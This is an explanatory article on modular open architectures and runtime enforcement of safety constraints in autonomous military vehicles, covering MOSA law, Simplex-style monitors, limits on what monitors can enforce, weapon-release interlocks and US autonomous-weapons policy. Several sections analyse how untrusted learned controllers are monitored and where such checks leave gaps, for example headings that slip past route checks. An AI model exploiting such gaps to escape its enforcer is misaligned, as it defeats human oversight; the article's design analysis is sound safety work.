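# Modular open architectures and the runtime enforcement of safety constraints in autonomous vehicles

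## What modular open architectures and runtime enforcement are

A vehicle with a modular open architecture is made of separable parts whose interface specifications other companies can read, so the owner can change one part and keep the rest. Runtime enforcement keeps a vehicle within stated limits while it operates. A small trusted component checks the commands of a less trusted one and changes any that would break a limit. Engineers developed the two ideas for different reasons but now use them together in unmanned aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, because the part that owners most want to change is often the software that decides what the vehicle does. That software increasingly contains neural networks that nobody can fully check in advance.

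An unmanned aircraft might carry two separate sets of software. The flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying by moving the control surfaces, holding the wings level and keeping the airspeed above the stall. The mission autonomy decides where the aircraft should go and what it should do there, and sends the flight autonomy orders such as a heading, an altitude and a speed. If a supplier produced part of the mission autonomy by training a neural network on simulated flights, and a rival offered a better one a year later, the operator could replace the first with the second without changing the flight autonomy.

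Each body of software in that example is a module, a part that somebody can take out and replace. The interface is the agreed boundary between modules, and it specifies which messages may cross, in what units and how often. A reference architecture is a template that fixes which functions go in which module and what passes between modules, so that the rival's product fits this aircraft and any other built to the same template. Building vehicles this way is called the modular open systems approach, or MOSA. Learned software gets its behaviour from training on data, while conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote.

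The US Air Force has come close to the example. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the service hopes to field at least 1,000 of them. In February 2026, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026), the service announced that both of its prototypes had taken on mission software from outside suppliers by way of a government-owned template, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A with software from Collins Aerospace, and for more than four hours the aircraft followed commands that a human operator sent from the ground. Anduril had integrated Shield AI's software into its YFQ-44A and was still looking forward to the first flight with it. (Edwards (2026), in *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms*, has both suppliers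 already in flight test, but Anduril's own statement is the better guide.)

So one template has served two airframes and two software suppliers. This falls short of the swap described above, since Air Force Times does not report that one supplier's software replaced another's on any aircraft, or describe either product as learned.

### What US law requires

U.S. law requires major defence acquisition programmes to use a modular open system approach "to the maximum extent practicable". The requirement, in section 4401 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, applies to programmes that received Milestone A or Milestone B approval (formal decision points early in development) after January 1, 2019. Congress passed it in December 2016 and extended it to other defence programmes in 2021.

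The statute defines the approach as an integrated business and technical strategy with four elements:

- The design is modular and uses modular system interfaces between its major systems and components.
- Somebody verifies those interfaces. They must either comply with widely supported, consensus-based standards, where suitable ones exist, or come with a machine-readable description of how values validly pass between components, a machine-readable account of how the interface relates to existing standards, and documentation of what each field means.
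- The architecture lets the owner add, remove or replace major components throughout the life of the platform.
- The strategy complies with the separate rules on rights in technical data, which govern what the government may do with a supplier's design information.

The same section defines a "modular system" as one that can run without another specific system running at the same time, that communicates through interfaces, and that people can separate and recombine with other systems. An interface is any shared boundary with defined physical, logical and functional characteristics. This includes electrical, mechanical and radio-frequency connections as well as software, so a mounting bracket can be an interface. The Defense Standardization Program's *Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA)* defines the approach more plainly as a technical and business strategy for designing an affordable and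 adaptable system.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, did not change this definition. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions* lists one change to section 4401 from that act, a new cross-reference for the term "major weapon system". Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes larger changes to sections 4402 and 4403, which used to call for major interfaces to incorporate commercial and consensus-based standards as far as practicable. They now call for interfaces that are "adequately designated and defined" and documented well enough for a third party to integrate its own module. A programme can therefore satisfy those sections with a well-documented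 interface of its own, whereas the old text favoured a common standard. The wording may change again, because the House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* includes a section 814 on the modular requirement and technical data rights.

Congress's stated aims are incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability, and the benefits it hoped for include lower cost, shorter schedules and easier upgrades. Safety is not among the listed aims or benefits. The verification in the second element covers only the interface, so a module meets it by sending correctly formed messages with correctly documented fields, regardless of what those messages make the vehicle do.

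Congress wanted modular open architectures for other purposes, but they also suit safety enforcement. If every order from the mission autonomy to the flight autonomy has to cross one documented boundary, an engineer can put a checker there and use the interface documents to look up what each order means. In a vehicle whose software is one undivided program, the engineer would first have to find where the orders are.

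### Why learned software resists verification

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements. For conventional flight software, engineers do much of this by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. If the software must never order an altitude below 500 feet, for example, a programmer writes a comparison that rejects lower values, a reviewer can point to the line, and a tester can try a value on each side of the limit. If both tests pass, engineers have good reason to expect untested values to behave like the tested ones, because the same line handles all of them.

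A neural network has no such line. Its output comes from arithmetic on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. The code for this arithmetic is the same whether the network is excellent or useless, so a reviewer could read all of it and learn nothing about altitude.

That leaves testing, and here the inference from tested to untested cases is much weaker. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways this inference fails. Networks encounter objects that were absent from their training data. An adversary can also change an input too slightly for a person to notice and cause the network to return a wrong answer with high confidence. Printed patches and 3D-printed objects placed in the scene can do the same without access to the computer. The usual software and hardware for running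 networks are also designed for average speed rather than worst-case speed, so a correct answer may arrive too late to be useful.

More testing does not solve the problem. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion, which Hobbs and colleagues express in flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours. Military drones need not meet the airliner standard, and one a thousand times looser would take the same fleet only six weeks of continuous flight. But the count restarts whenever the software changes, because retraining can alter the network's behaviour anywhere, and the modular approach is meant to allow frequent software changes.

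Some researchers try to prove properties of networks directly. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable efforts to do so but judge that the systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Nesti and colleagues do not use such methods and treat every learned component as untrustworthy by definition. This is best read as a design decision. The network may be very good, but the vehicle's safety should not depend on anyone having shown that it is.

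### The runtime assurance pattern

Runtime assurance (RTA) acts on that decision by moving the check from the laboratory to the moment of operation. The less trusted controller, human or software, is the primary controller. Between it and the vehicle sits the enforcer, which contains a monitor and a means of intervention, in the simplest designs a backup controller. Each time the primary controller issues a command, the same steps follow:

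1. The monitor takes in the state of the vehicle (position, speed and so on) and the command that the primary controller wants.
2. It judges whether the vehicle is about to break a constraint.
3. If not, the command goes through unaltered.
4. If so, the enforcer replaces the command with one from the backup controller, or alters it just enough to keep the vehicle safe. The choice between replacing and altering has a mathematics of its own.

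The judgement in the second step has to take into account what will happen next, because a monitor that reacts only when the limit is reached is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time to avoid a crash.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 is a clear example of runtime enforcement, though it contains no learned software. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious. At about the time of the third call the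 system, which had been on the jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the pilot was the primary controller, and the enforcer needed only the state of the aircraft and a manoeuvre that would save it, whatever the reason for the dive.

The pattern is attractive for learned software because the enforcer does not depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues argue that checking the enforcer gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the primary controller changes. This avoids a lot of repeated work for an owner who wants to replace a vehicle's mission autonomy every few months. However, any guarantee about the enforcer relies on a mathematical model of the vehicle, and it fails if the real vehicle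 differs too much from the model. Hobbs and colleagues also present RTA as a way to add confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. That seems right on practical grounds alone, since a vehicle whose backup controller has to take over every few seconds may stay safe but will make little progress on its mission.

The pattern goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, before the current interest in neural networks. Nesti and colleagues describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. It was first used to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system kept running. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Sha published in 2001, sets out the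 general idea that designers can keep a complex component and its performance, provided that something simple enough to verify can overrule it.

Simplex was therefore partly a way to install new control software without making the machine's safety depend on it. Later engineers put learned controllers in the untrusted position and kept the rest of the design. Nesti and colleagues did this with a small wheeled rover and a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright, and found that the fallback prevented faults that the learned component would have caused. Both are modest laboratory systems, so the result supports the general pattern more than any particular claim about aircraft.

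### Replaceable and bounded

A modular open systems approach (MOSA) aims to make modules replaceable, meaning that the owner can swap one for another without redesigning the rest of the vehicle. Runtime assurance aims to bound a module's behaviour, so that the vehicle stays within stated constraints whatever the module commands. These are separate properties, though they are easily confused.

Public statements tend to blur the difference between modularity and runtime enforcement, usually without saying anything false. The Air Force's Colonel Timothy Helfrich told the press that the best algorithms could go quickly onto any compliant platform, which is a claim about replacing software. General Atomics, according to Air Force Times, stressed how precisely its aircraft carried out the software's commands. That precision is good evidence that the interface works, but it is no evidence that the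 commands are good, because the aircraft would carry out bad ones just as precisely.

Suppose two drones must stay at least 500 feet above the ground. The first follows a published reference architecture that lets its owner replace the mission software, but it has no enforcer, so nothing prevents it from flying too low. The owner installs new mission software, which passes every interface test. On the first flight, the software orders the drone to cross a 2,300-foot ridge at an altitude of 2,000 feet. The message uses the right units, has the altitude in the altitude field, and arrives on time. The flight autonomy holds that altitude to within a few feet, and the drone hits the ridge.

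The second drone is an older design in which one company's program does everything from route planning to moving the control surfaces. Nobody else can replace any part of the program, and the owner would have to buy most of a new aircraft to replace it. But the maker also fitted a separate ground-avoidance unit, which compares the drone's path with a terrain map and forces a climb when the clearance gets too small. This unit bounds what the program can do, so given the same order, the drone climbs over the ridge.

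A designer could have both by putting the second drone's ground-avoidance unit at the first drone's interface. The bound would still cover only height above the ground. The unit does not account for other aircraft, closed airspace or remaining fuel, so new mission software could mishandle any of these without triggering it.

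## Deciding which constraints can be enforced at run time

A ground-avoidance unit enforces the rule "do not hit the ground" by comparing the aircraft's predicted height with the height of the terrain. Engineers cannot reduce every rule for a vehicle to a numerical comparison like this, and even when they can, an enforcer may be unable to guarantee that the vehicle follows the rule. Designers therefore start by sorting out which rules an enforcer can check and which of those it can guarantee.

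### From a wish to a condition

"Stay clear of other aircraft" is a wish. To make it checkable, an engineer has to settle which aircraft it covers, how far away is far enough and where to measure from, and then express the answer in quantities that the vehicle can measure. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a wingman flying at the same altitude as a lead aircraft, under the rule that the two never come within 30 metres of each other. Eight numbers describe the situation: two position coordinates for each aircraft, and the speed of each along the same two directions. Together they make up the state, and the rule becomes a condition on it:

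√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

Here L marks the lead and W the wingman. The left side is the distance between them minus 30, so it is negative exactly when the aircraft are too close. A vehicle with several rules has one such expression for each, and the constraint set contains all states in which every expression is zero or more.

The formula is more specific than the informal requirement, so an engineer should check that its details match what was intended. It measures the distance between two points, so two aircraft with 20-metre wingspans could fly side by side at the permitted minimum with 10 metres between their wingtips. It leaves out height because both aircraft in the example are at the same altitude. If it were used for aircraft at different altitudes, it would count a wingman passing a kilometre overhead as a violation. It also ignores any third aircraft.

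### Why a permitted state can already be doomed

A wingman that meets the condition now may not be able to keep meeting it. Suppose it is directly behind the lead and closing at 20 metres per second, the lead holds its speed, and the wingman can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second. Braking to the lead's speed takes four seconds and shrinks the gap by 40 metres. If the gap is 50 metres when braking starts, it is only 20 metres more than the rule requires. The wingman will therefore break the rule unless it can turn, climb or descend out of the way in time, even though no instrument shows a violation yet.

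The safe set excludes such states. In the definition that Hobbs and colleagues use, it lies inside the constraint set, and a vehicle that starts in it always stays in it under a given controller. If the wingman can only brake, the safe set contains every state in which the gap is at least 30 + v²/10 metres, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The minimum gap is therefore 40 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, 70 metres at 20 and 190 metres at 40.

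Unlike the constraint set, which depends only on the rule, the safe set also depends on the vehicle. A wingman with half the braking power would need 110 metres at a closing speed of 20. The safe set also depends on what is assumed about the lead, because the wingman needs a larger gap if the lead might brake hard. Hobbs and colleagues note that no achievable controller can generally make the whole constraint set safe, because a vehicle's controls only partly determine where it goes next. Finding the safe set of a real aircraft is much harder than in this example, and the method depends on the type of enforcer.

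### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Before most of this work on vehicles, Fred Schneider studied the limits of enforcement in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which have the form "this never happens".

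The monitor observes only one run of the program, so the policy must be a condition that each run meets or fails by itself. The monitor has no information about future steps, and the program might stop at any point, so it cannot allow a violation that later steps might correct. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these requirements therefore forbids some definite event that later steps cannot undo.

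A run-time monitor cannot enforce a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen. However long the good thing has been delayed, it might still happen, so the monitor never observes a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can just do nothing.

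A drone's instructions can also include both safety and liveness properties. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a planned flight to deliver a spare part to Hohe See, a wind farm in the German Bight. The drone must get the operator's permission before crossing the boundary. An enforcer can guarantee this safety property by holding the drone outside, but it cannot guarantee the delivery, a liveness property, by blocking actions.

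Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is broken at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent this because time still passes. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), generalized this into a test that separates the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure. An enforcer cannot prevent the failure, but it can refuse the logins, so the rule is enforceable. In another, the system must answer every request within three units of time. That rule is unenforceable because the violation is completed by a clock tick, which an enforcer cannot prevent.

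An enforcer can observe but not prevent much of what happens to an aircraft, including wind, engine failure and the movements of other traffic. The rule "Never release a weapon within ten seconds of losing the radio link" passes the test of Basin and colleagues. The 30-metre rule does not pass as it stands, because the lead's pilot could turn into the wingman. An enforcer on the wingman can guarantee only that the two will stay 30 metres apart as long as the lead manoeuvres within assumed limits. The safe set can be understood in the same way, since once the vehicle is outside it, it is too late to prevent the violation.

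### An aircraft cannot simply halt

Halting is a reasonable response for a program because a stopped program usually does no further harm. But an aircraft that stops receiving control commands at 3,000 feet keeps moving, probably in an unintended direction.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. It requires that the monitor's output always obey the policy and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys it. Under these requirements, the paper proves that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property. They can also enforce some policies that are not safety properties, because they can hold actions back. For example, if a program must eventually record an audit, the monitor can withhold all the program's actions, while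 making it appear to the program that each one has gone through, and release them once the audit step appears. If that step never comes, the monitor never releases the actions.

The ability to insert actions is useful for an aircraft because the enforcer can level the wings, climb, or fly a holding pattern in place of a manoeuvre it has blocked. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically may be able to stop somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft can circle on a path it has checked in advance. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle safely only while it has fuel.

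The acceptable last resort also varies with the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the offshore drone may deliberately crash into the sea to spare people and turbines. A drone carrying humanitarian aid is not allowed to crash deliberately, because it has no known safe place to come down and the relief effort may need it for further flights. Somebody has to choose the last resort before take-off, and the enforcer then carries it out.

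Holding actions back is much less useful in flight. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that the technique fails when an action needs a response from outside, as an email does, or when it would have a different effect later. Almost every flight command has both problems. If a monitor held a rudder command for five seconds while it checked whether the whole manoeuvre was acceptable, the aircraft would have moved by the time the command reached the rudder. A drone's enforcer therefore cannot use their result to guarantee that the mission is completed.

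A designer can sometimes rewrite a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen, as a prohibition that an enforcer can check continually. For example, "eventually land at a permitted site" can become "never let the fuel fall below what it takes to reach the nearest permitted site, plus a reserve." The enforcer can then turn the aircraft towards the site when fuel reaches that limit. The new rule is weaker, since an engine may fail or the site may close on the way, but it is probably what the operator needed.

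### Three groups of constraints

All of these results assume that the monitor can determine whether a given sequence of actions breaks the rule, a formal condition that Ligatti and colleagues call decidability. For real vehicles, this condition usually matters most. Constraints fall into three groups according to how well they meet it: those that can be measured directly, those that can be measured through a proxy, and those that depend on judgement.

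An enforcer can check some constraints directly by comparing a sensor reading with a fixed limit. These include an altitude floor, a geofence (a boundary drawn as a list of map coordinates), and limits on speed and load factor (the ratio of lift to weight, which pilots feel as g). Sensor readings may be wrong, so each check needs a margin. The enforcer must also act well before the aircraft reaches the limit. For example, an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of almost 1.8 kilometres, so if it is heading straight at a geofence, it must start its turn at least that far away.

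Other constraints, such as distance from people, concern something that no sensor measures, so the engineer has to choose a measurable proxy. A population map records where people live, which is a poor guide to where they are at a given moment. A camera with a detector finds many of the people in view, but not all. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone whose route crosses the site of a motorway accident. The drone must not endanger the people at the site or the rescue helicopters above it. A temporary no-fly circle around the reported position is a sensible proxy, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the report.

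Schneider's analysis offers a way to judge a proxy. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any policy that the stricter one implies, but it forbids some harmless behaviour. The strictest policy forbids everything, which for a drone means never taking off. "Stay 500 metres from every mapped building" protects everybody inside those buildings, though it also keeps the drone out of a lot of empty airspace. It does not protect a hiker, because keeping away from buildings does not imply keeping away from hikers. Likewise, "stay 150 metres from every person the camera detects" does not protect people the camera misses.

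The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea show how a proxy can conflict with the rule it stands for. When two powered vessels are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. An enforcer can estimate the risk by projecting both courses forward to find the closest point of approach. If another ship is 4,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, and the distance ahead is shrinking by 10 metres per second, the two will pass 300 metres apart in 400 seconds. The engineer might require at least 500 metres, in which case the enforcer would turn the vessel.

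But the regulations also require the other vessel in a crossing to hold its course and speed at first, so that its movements are predictable. An enforcer that turned this vessel early to preserve 500 metres could break the rule and confuse the ship that was about to give way. The duties also change if the vessel it meets is fishing or cannot manoeuvre, which a person or system has to recognise from that vessel's lights and shapes. The regulations also call for action "in ample time" and "good seamanship", neither of which has an agreed numerical definition. An enforcer can maintain a minimum passing distance, but this is only part of complying with the regulations.

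Constraints in the judgement group have no adequate proxy. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on combatants and military objectives, and forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also protects anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An attack on a lawful target is still forbidden if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. These rules depend on what people intend, what they are doing and why, and what a commander expects to gain. A programmer can set a maximum number of expected civilian casualties, but military advantage has no unit that can be compared with that number, and a limit that suits one target may be far too high for another.

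A run-time monitor cannot enforce "never attack an unlawful target" because nobody can supply a test for whether a target is unlawful. Schneider's theorem does not rule out enforcement, since the constraint has the form of a safety property.

### Weapon release

Releasing a weapon involves all three groups of constraints, and in one respect it suits enforcement unusually well. The release is a single event that an enforcer can prevent, and a weapon that stays on its rack is in a stable condition. Halting, which is useless for the aircraft, works for the weapon. (It may be bad for the troops who asked for the strike, so blocking is not free of cost.)

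An interlock is a device that prevents an action until certain conditions hold. A release interlock might require all of the following:

- a valid authorization from a human with the authority to give it, carrying a cryptographic signature and naming this weapon and this engagement
- an aircraft position and a predicted impact point inside the permitted area
- a present time, and a predicted time of impact, inside the permitted window

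The predictions are necessary because the enforcer usually cannot prevent a violation after release. If the permitted window for impact closes at noon and the weapon takes 60 seconds to fall, the last acceptable release is at 11:59.

The interlock also has to cover every route to release. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. On an aircraft, the hidden routes might include an emergency jettison circuit or a maintenance mode. Ligatti and colleagues mention that a monitor cannot insert an action for which it lacks the secret key. A designer can use this limitation as a further precaution by giving the enforcer the means to check an authorization but not to create one. A fault in the enforcer's software might then wrongly allow a release, but it could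 not create a false human approval.

Suppose a classifier labels a water tanker as a missile launcher. The operator looks at a grainy image with the label already on it, agrees, and signs the authorization. The truck is in the permitted area and the time is within the permitted window, so every check passes and the weapon destroys the tanker. The interlock has worked correctly, because it established that an authorized person approved this release at this place and time, but it had no independent evidence of what the truck was.

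Adding conditions helps less than it might seem. The interlock could require a classifier confidence of 98 per cent, but that figure comes from the component whose reliability is in question. A second human approval is much less valuable if both people are looking at the same labelled image than if the second person has different information.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known early attempt to go further. He described an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, in a 2007 technical report and in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). It occupies the same position as an enforcer, but its constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

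Arkin wrote these constraints in a formal logic as prohibitions and obligations. The governor permits lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it, so the default is to hold fire. It then searches the available weapons and aiming points for a combination whose expected civilian harm is acceptable given the military importance of the target, and blocks the attack if there is none. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withholds fire because of the location.

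The cemetery is an easy case for such a system because a map can show its boundary. The main criticism, which the computer scientist Noel Sharkey pressed for years, concerns the facts that the system's logic depends on. A rule against attacking civilians works only if the machine can identify them, and Sharkey argued that sensors and software could not do so in real wars, where fighters may wear no uniform. He also objected that nobody has a way to calculate proportionality. Simulated scenarios do not answer his criticism, because they supply facts that the system would have to establish for itself in a real war.

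Arkin replied that the right comparison is with human soldiers, who kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge as well as by mistake. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for better information before firing. He proposed using the technology only in narrow circumstances, and only after it had shown that it could do at least as well as soldiers. He favoured a moratorium until then rather than a permanent ban.

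This is a serious argument, but it does not show that the constraint can be enforced at run time. "Fewer unlawful killings than soldiers would commit" is a claim about error rates over many engagements, and only evidence about how well the whole system identifies targets can support it. The governor's logic provides none of that evidence. Better classifiers since 2009 have weakened the claim that machines cannot recognise objects, but recognising a rifle is far from establishing that the person holding it is a lawful target.

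### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy leaves this judgement with people, though less strictly than many accounts suggest. The Department of Defense set out the policy in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which took effect on January 25, 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

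The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires a demanding review by senior officials unless the weapon qualifies for an exemption. It neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" to approve each shot, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. The 2023 version kept this approach, with reviews before formal development and again before fielding. Exempt systems include some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the revision added ethical principles for AI and a flowchart of the decisions that officials must make. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the result an inadequate response to the ethical and legal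 concerns.

One provision of the directive could almost serve as a specification for an interlock. Weapons must complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and if they cannot, they must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. An enforcer can check the time and location, though the directive does not require one. Reviewers have to assess whether human judgement is "appropriate", because no device on the aircraft can measure it.

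The text may soon be replaced. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A presidential memorandum from early that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the department to use it to tighten the definitions. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

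NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision to targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice does shift, the authorization check in a release interlock would have to change too. An interlock that now checks for a signed approval might instead check for the absence of a veto. It would then treat a jammed radio link as approval, unless its designers also required the link to be working.

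## Separating mission autonomy from flight-critical software

An enforcer can act only on the instructions that pass through it. The designer decides which instructions those are by choosing where to divide the platform's software into a replaceable part and a trusted part. If the mission software sends one instruction an hour to patrol an area, the enforcer can compare that area with a map of closed airspace. If the mission software moves the rudder directly, the enforcer may receive fifty instructions a second, and no single instruction is enough to determine where the aircraft is going.

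### From a decision to a control surface

Suppose a drone is flying north at 200 metres per second and an altitude of 6,000 metres, with instructions to watch a stretch of sea to the east. Its mission autonomy chooses a patrol pattern and works out that the aircraft should now turn east. What follows might go like this:

1. The mission autonomy sends a message across the interface: heading 090 degrees, altitude 6,000 metres, speed 200 metres per second.
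2. The flight autonomy reads the message and accepts or refuses it.
3. Guidance software compares the ordered heading with the present one and picks a bank angle, say 45 degrees.
4. Control software works out how far the ailerons must move to roll the aircraft to that angle. It also raises the nose, because in a level turn at 45 degrees the wings have to lift 1.41 times the aircraft's weight.
5. Actuators move the surfaces, sensors measure how the aircraft responded, and the control software corrects the error.

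The aircraft turns at a rate of g tan φ / V, where g is the acceleration of gravity, φ the bank angle and V the speed. Here the rate is 2.8 degrees per second, so the turn takes about 32 seconds. Its radius, V² / (g tan φ), is about 4.1 kilometres. If the last two steps repeat 50 times a second, one message has produced about 1,600 sets of surface positions by the time the aircraft points east.

The designer of this drone put the boundary between mission autonomy and flight-critical software at the level of a manoeuvre, after the mission autonomy has turned its patrol into a heading. The boundary could have been higher, before that step, or lower, after the guidance software has chosen a bank angle.

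### Four places to cut

| Level of the cut | Example of an order | What the trusted side can check | What the mission software gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Watch this area until 14:00 | Whether the area, the time and the authorization are acceptable | Its choice of path, and most of its tactics |
| Route | A list of waypoints with altitudes and speeds | The whole path against terrain, closed airspace and fuel, before the aircraft flies it | Fast reactions between one accepted route and the next |
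| Manoeuvre | Heading 090, altitude 6,000 metres | Whether the aircraft can do this safely and still have a way out afterwards | Manoeuvres close to the limits |
| Actuator | Left aileron up four degrees | Surface limits, and the predicted motion over the next moments | Very little, but it now has to keep the aircraft flying |

A task is the easiest kind of order to judge by its purpose. But some program has to turn the task into a path, and if the software is divided at the task level, that program is on the trusted side. A planner that accounts for enemy radar, weather and fuel is large and hard to verify, and it is also the software that the owner most wants to improve. Dividing the software at the task level therefore tends to put the planner among the programs that should rarely change.

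If the software is divided at route level, the mission software plans the route and the trusted side checks it. The check is simple geometry, but it has to cover the legs and corners as well as the waypoints. If two waypoints are 20 kilometres apart and a closed circle of radius 3 kilometres is centred 1 kilometre to the side of their midpoint, both waypoints are about 10 kilometres from the centre, but the leg between them crosses the circle. If the drone in the example waits until it reaches a right-angled corner to begin its turn, it will finish the turn 4.1 kilometres outside the new leg.

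Separating the mission software from the flight-critical software adds delay. If the mission software needs two seconds to produce a new route and the checker needs one second to approve it, a drone flying at 200 metres per second covers 600 metres on the old route. This delay hardly matters on a patrol, but it may matter a great deal when a missile is approaching.

The mission software can change manoeuvre-level orders as fast as necessary, but the trusted side no longer receives the plan, so it cannot reject a bad one in advance. A hundred successive headings may each be harmless but together take the aircraft too far from home to return. The checker therefore has to keep its own running conditions, such as the rule about fuel and the nearest permitted landing site, and apply them to every order. It also has to check that each order would leave the aircraft inside its safe set.

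Dividing the software at the actuator commands gives learned software the most freedom but benefits the owner least. If commands arrive 50 times a second, the checker has about 20 milliseconds for each one, and the trusted side needs a complete flight controller in reserve. Every change to the mission software also changes how the aircraft flies. Because control surfaces differ between airframes, software that commands them directly would need rework or retraining to fly another type of aircraft.

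For a drone whose owner wants to replace the mission software often, the practical kinds of order for that software to send therefore range from routes to manoeuvres. A design can also accept both, but the enforcer then has to cover each kind, because the weakest check limits how well the mission software is constrained. If the trusted side compares routes with the airspace map but checks headings only for the risk of a stall, the mission software can fly the drone out of the permitted area by sending a series of headings.

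### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force divided the software of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) into mission autonomy and flight-critical software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is responsible for buying the aircraft, told a conference panel in February 2026 that the flight side includes whatever is "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software" (Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit learning how to use the aircraft, called the mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

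The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) also divide the work between companies. The aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy and integrates it with the rest of the autonomy, which a mission autonomy provider supplies. Both follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

The company that knows the airframe best is the sensible choice to write the software that keeps it flying. But two aircraft built to the same architecture will then have different flight autonomy software, written by competing companies. Unless the architecture specifies the safety limits, one aircraft might reject a command that the other would carry out.

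The first flights combining mission autonomy with separate flight-critical software took place in February 2026. General Atomics had already demonstrated automatic take-offs and landings of its YFQ-42A with separate flight autonomy software, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Military Embedded Systems reported that, for the flight with Collins's Sidekick software, an operator switched on the mission autonomy from a ground console.

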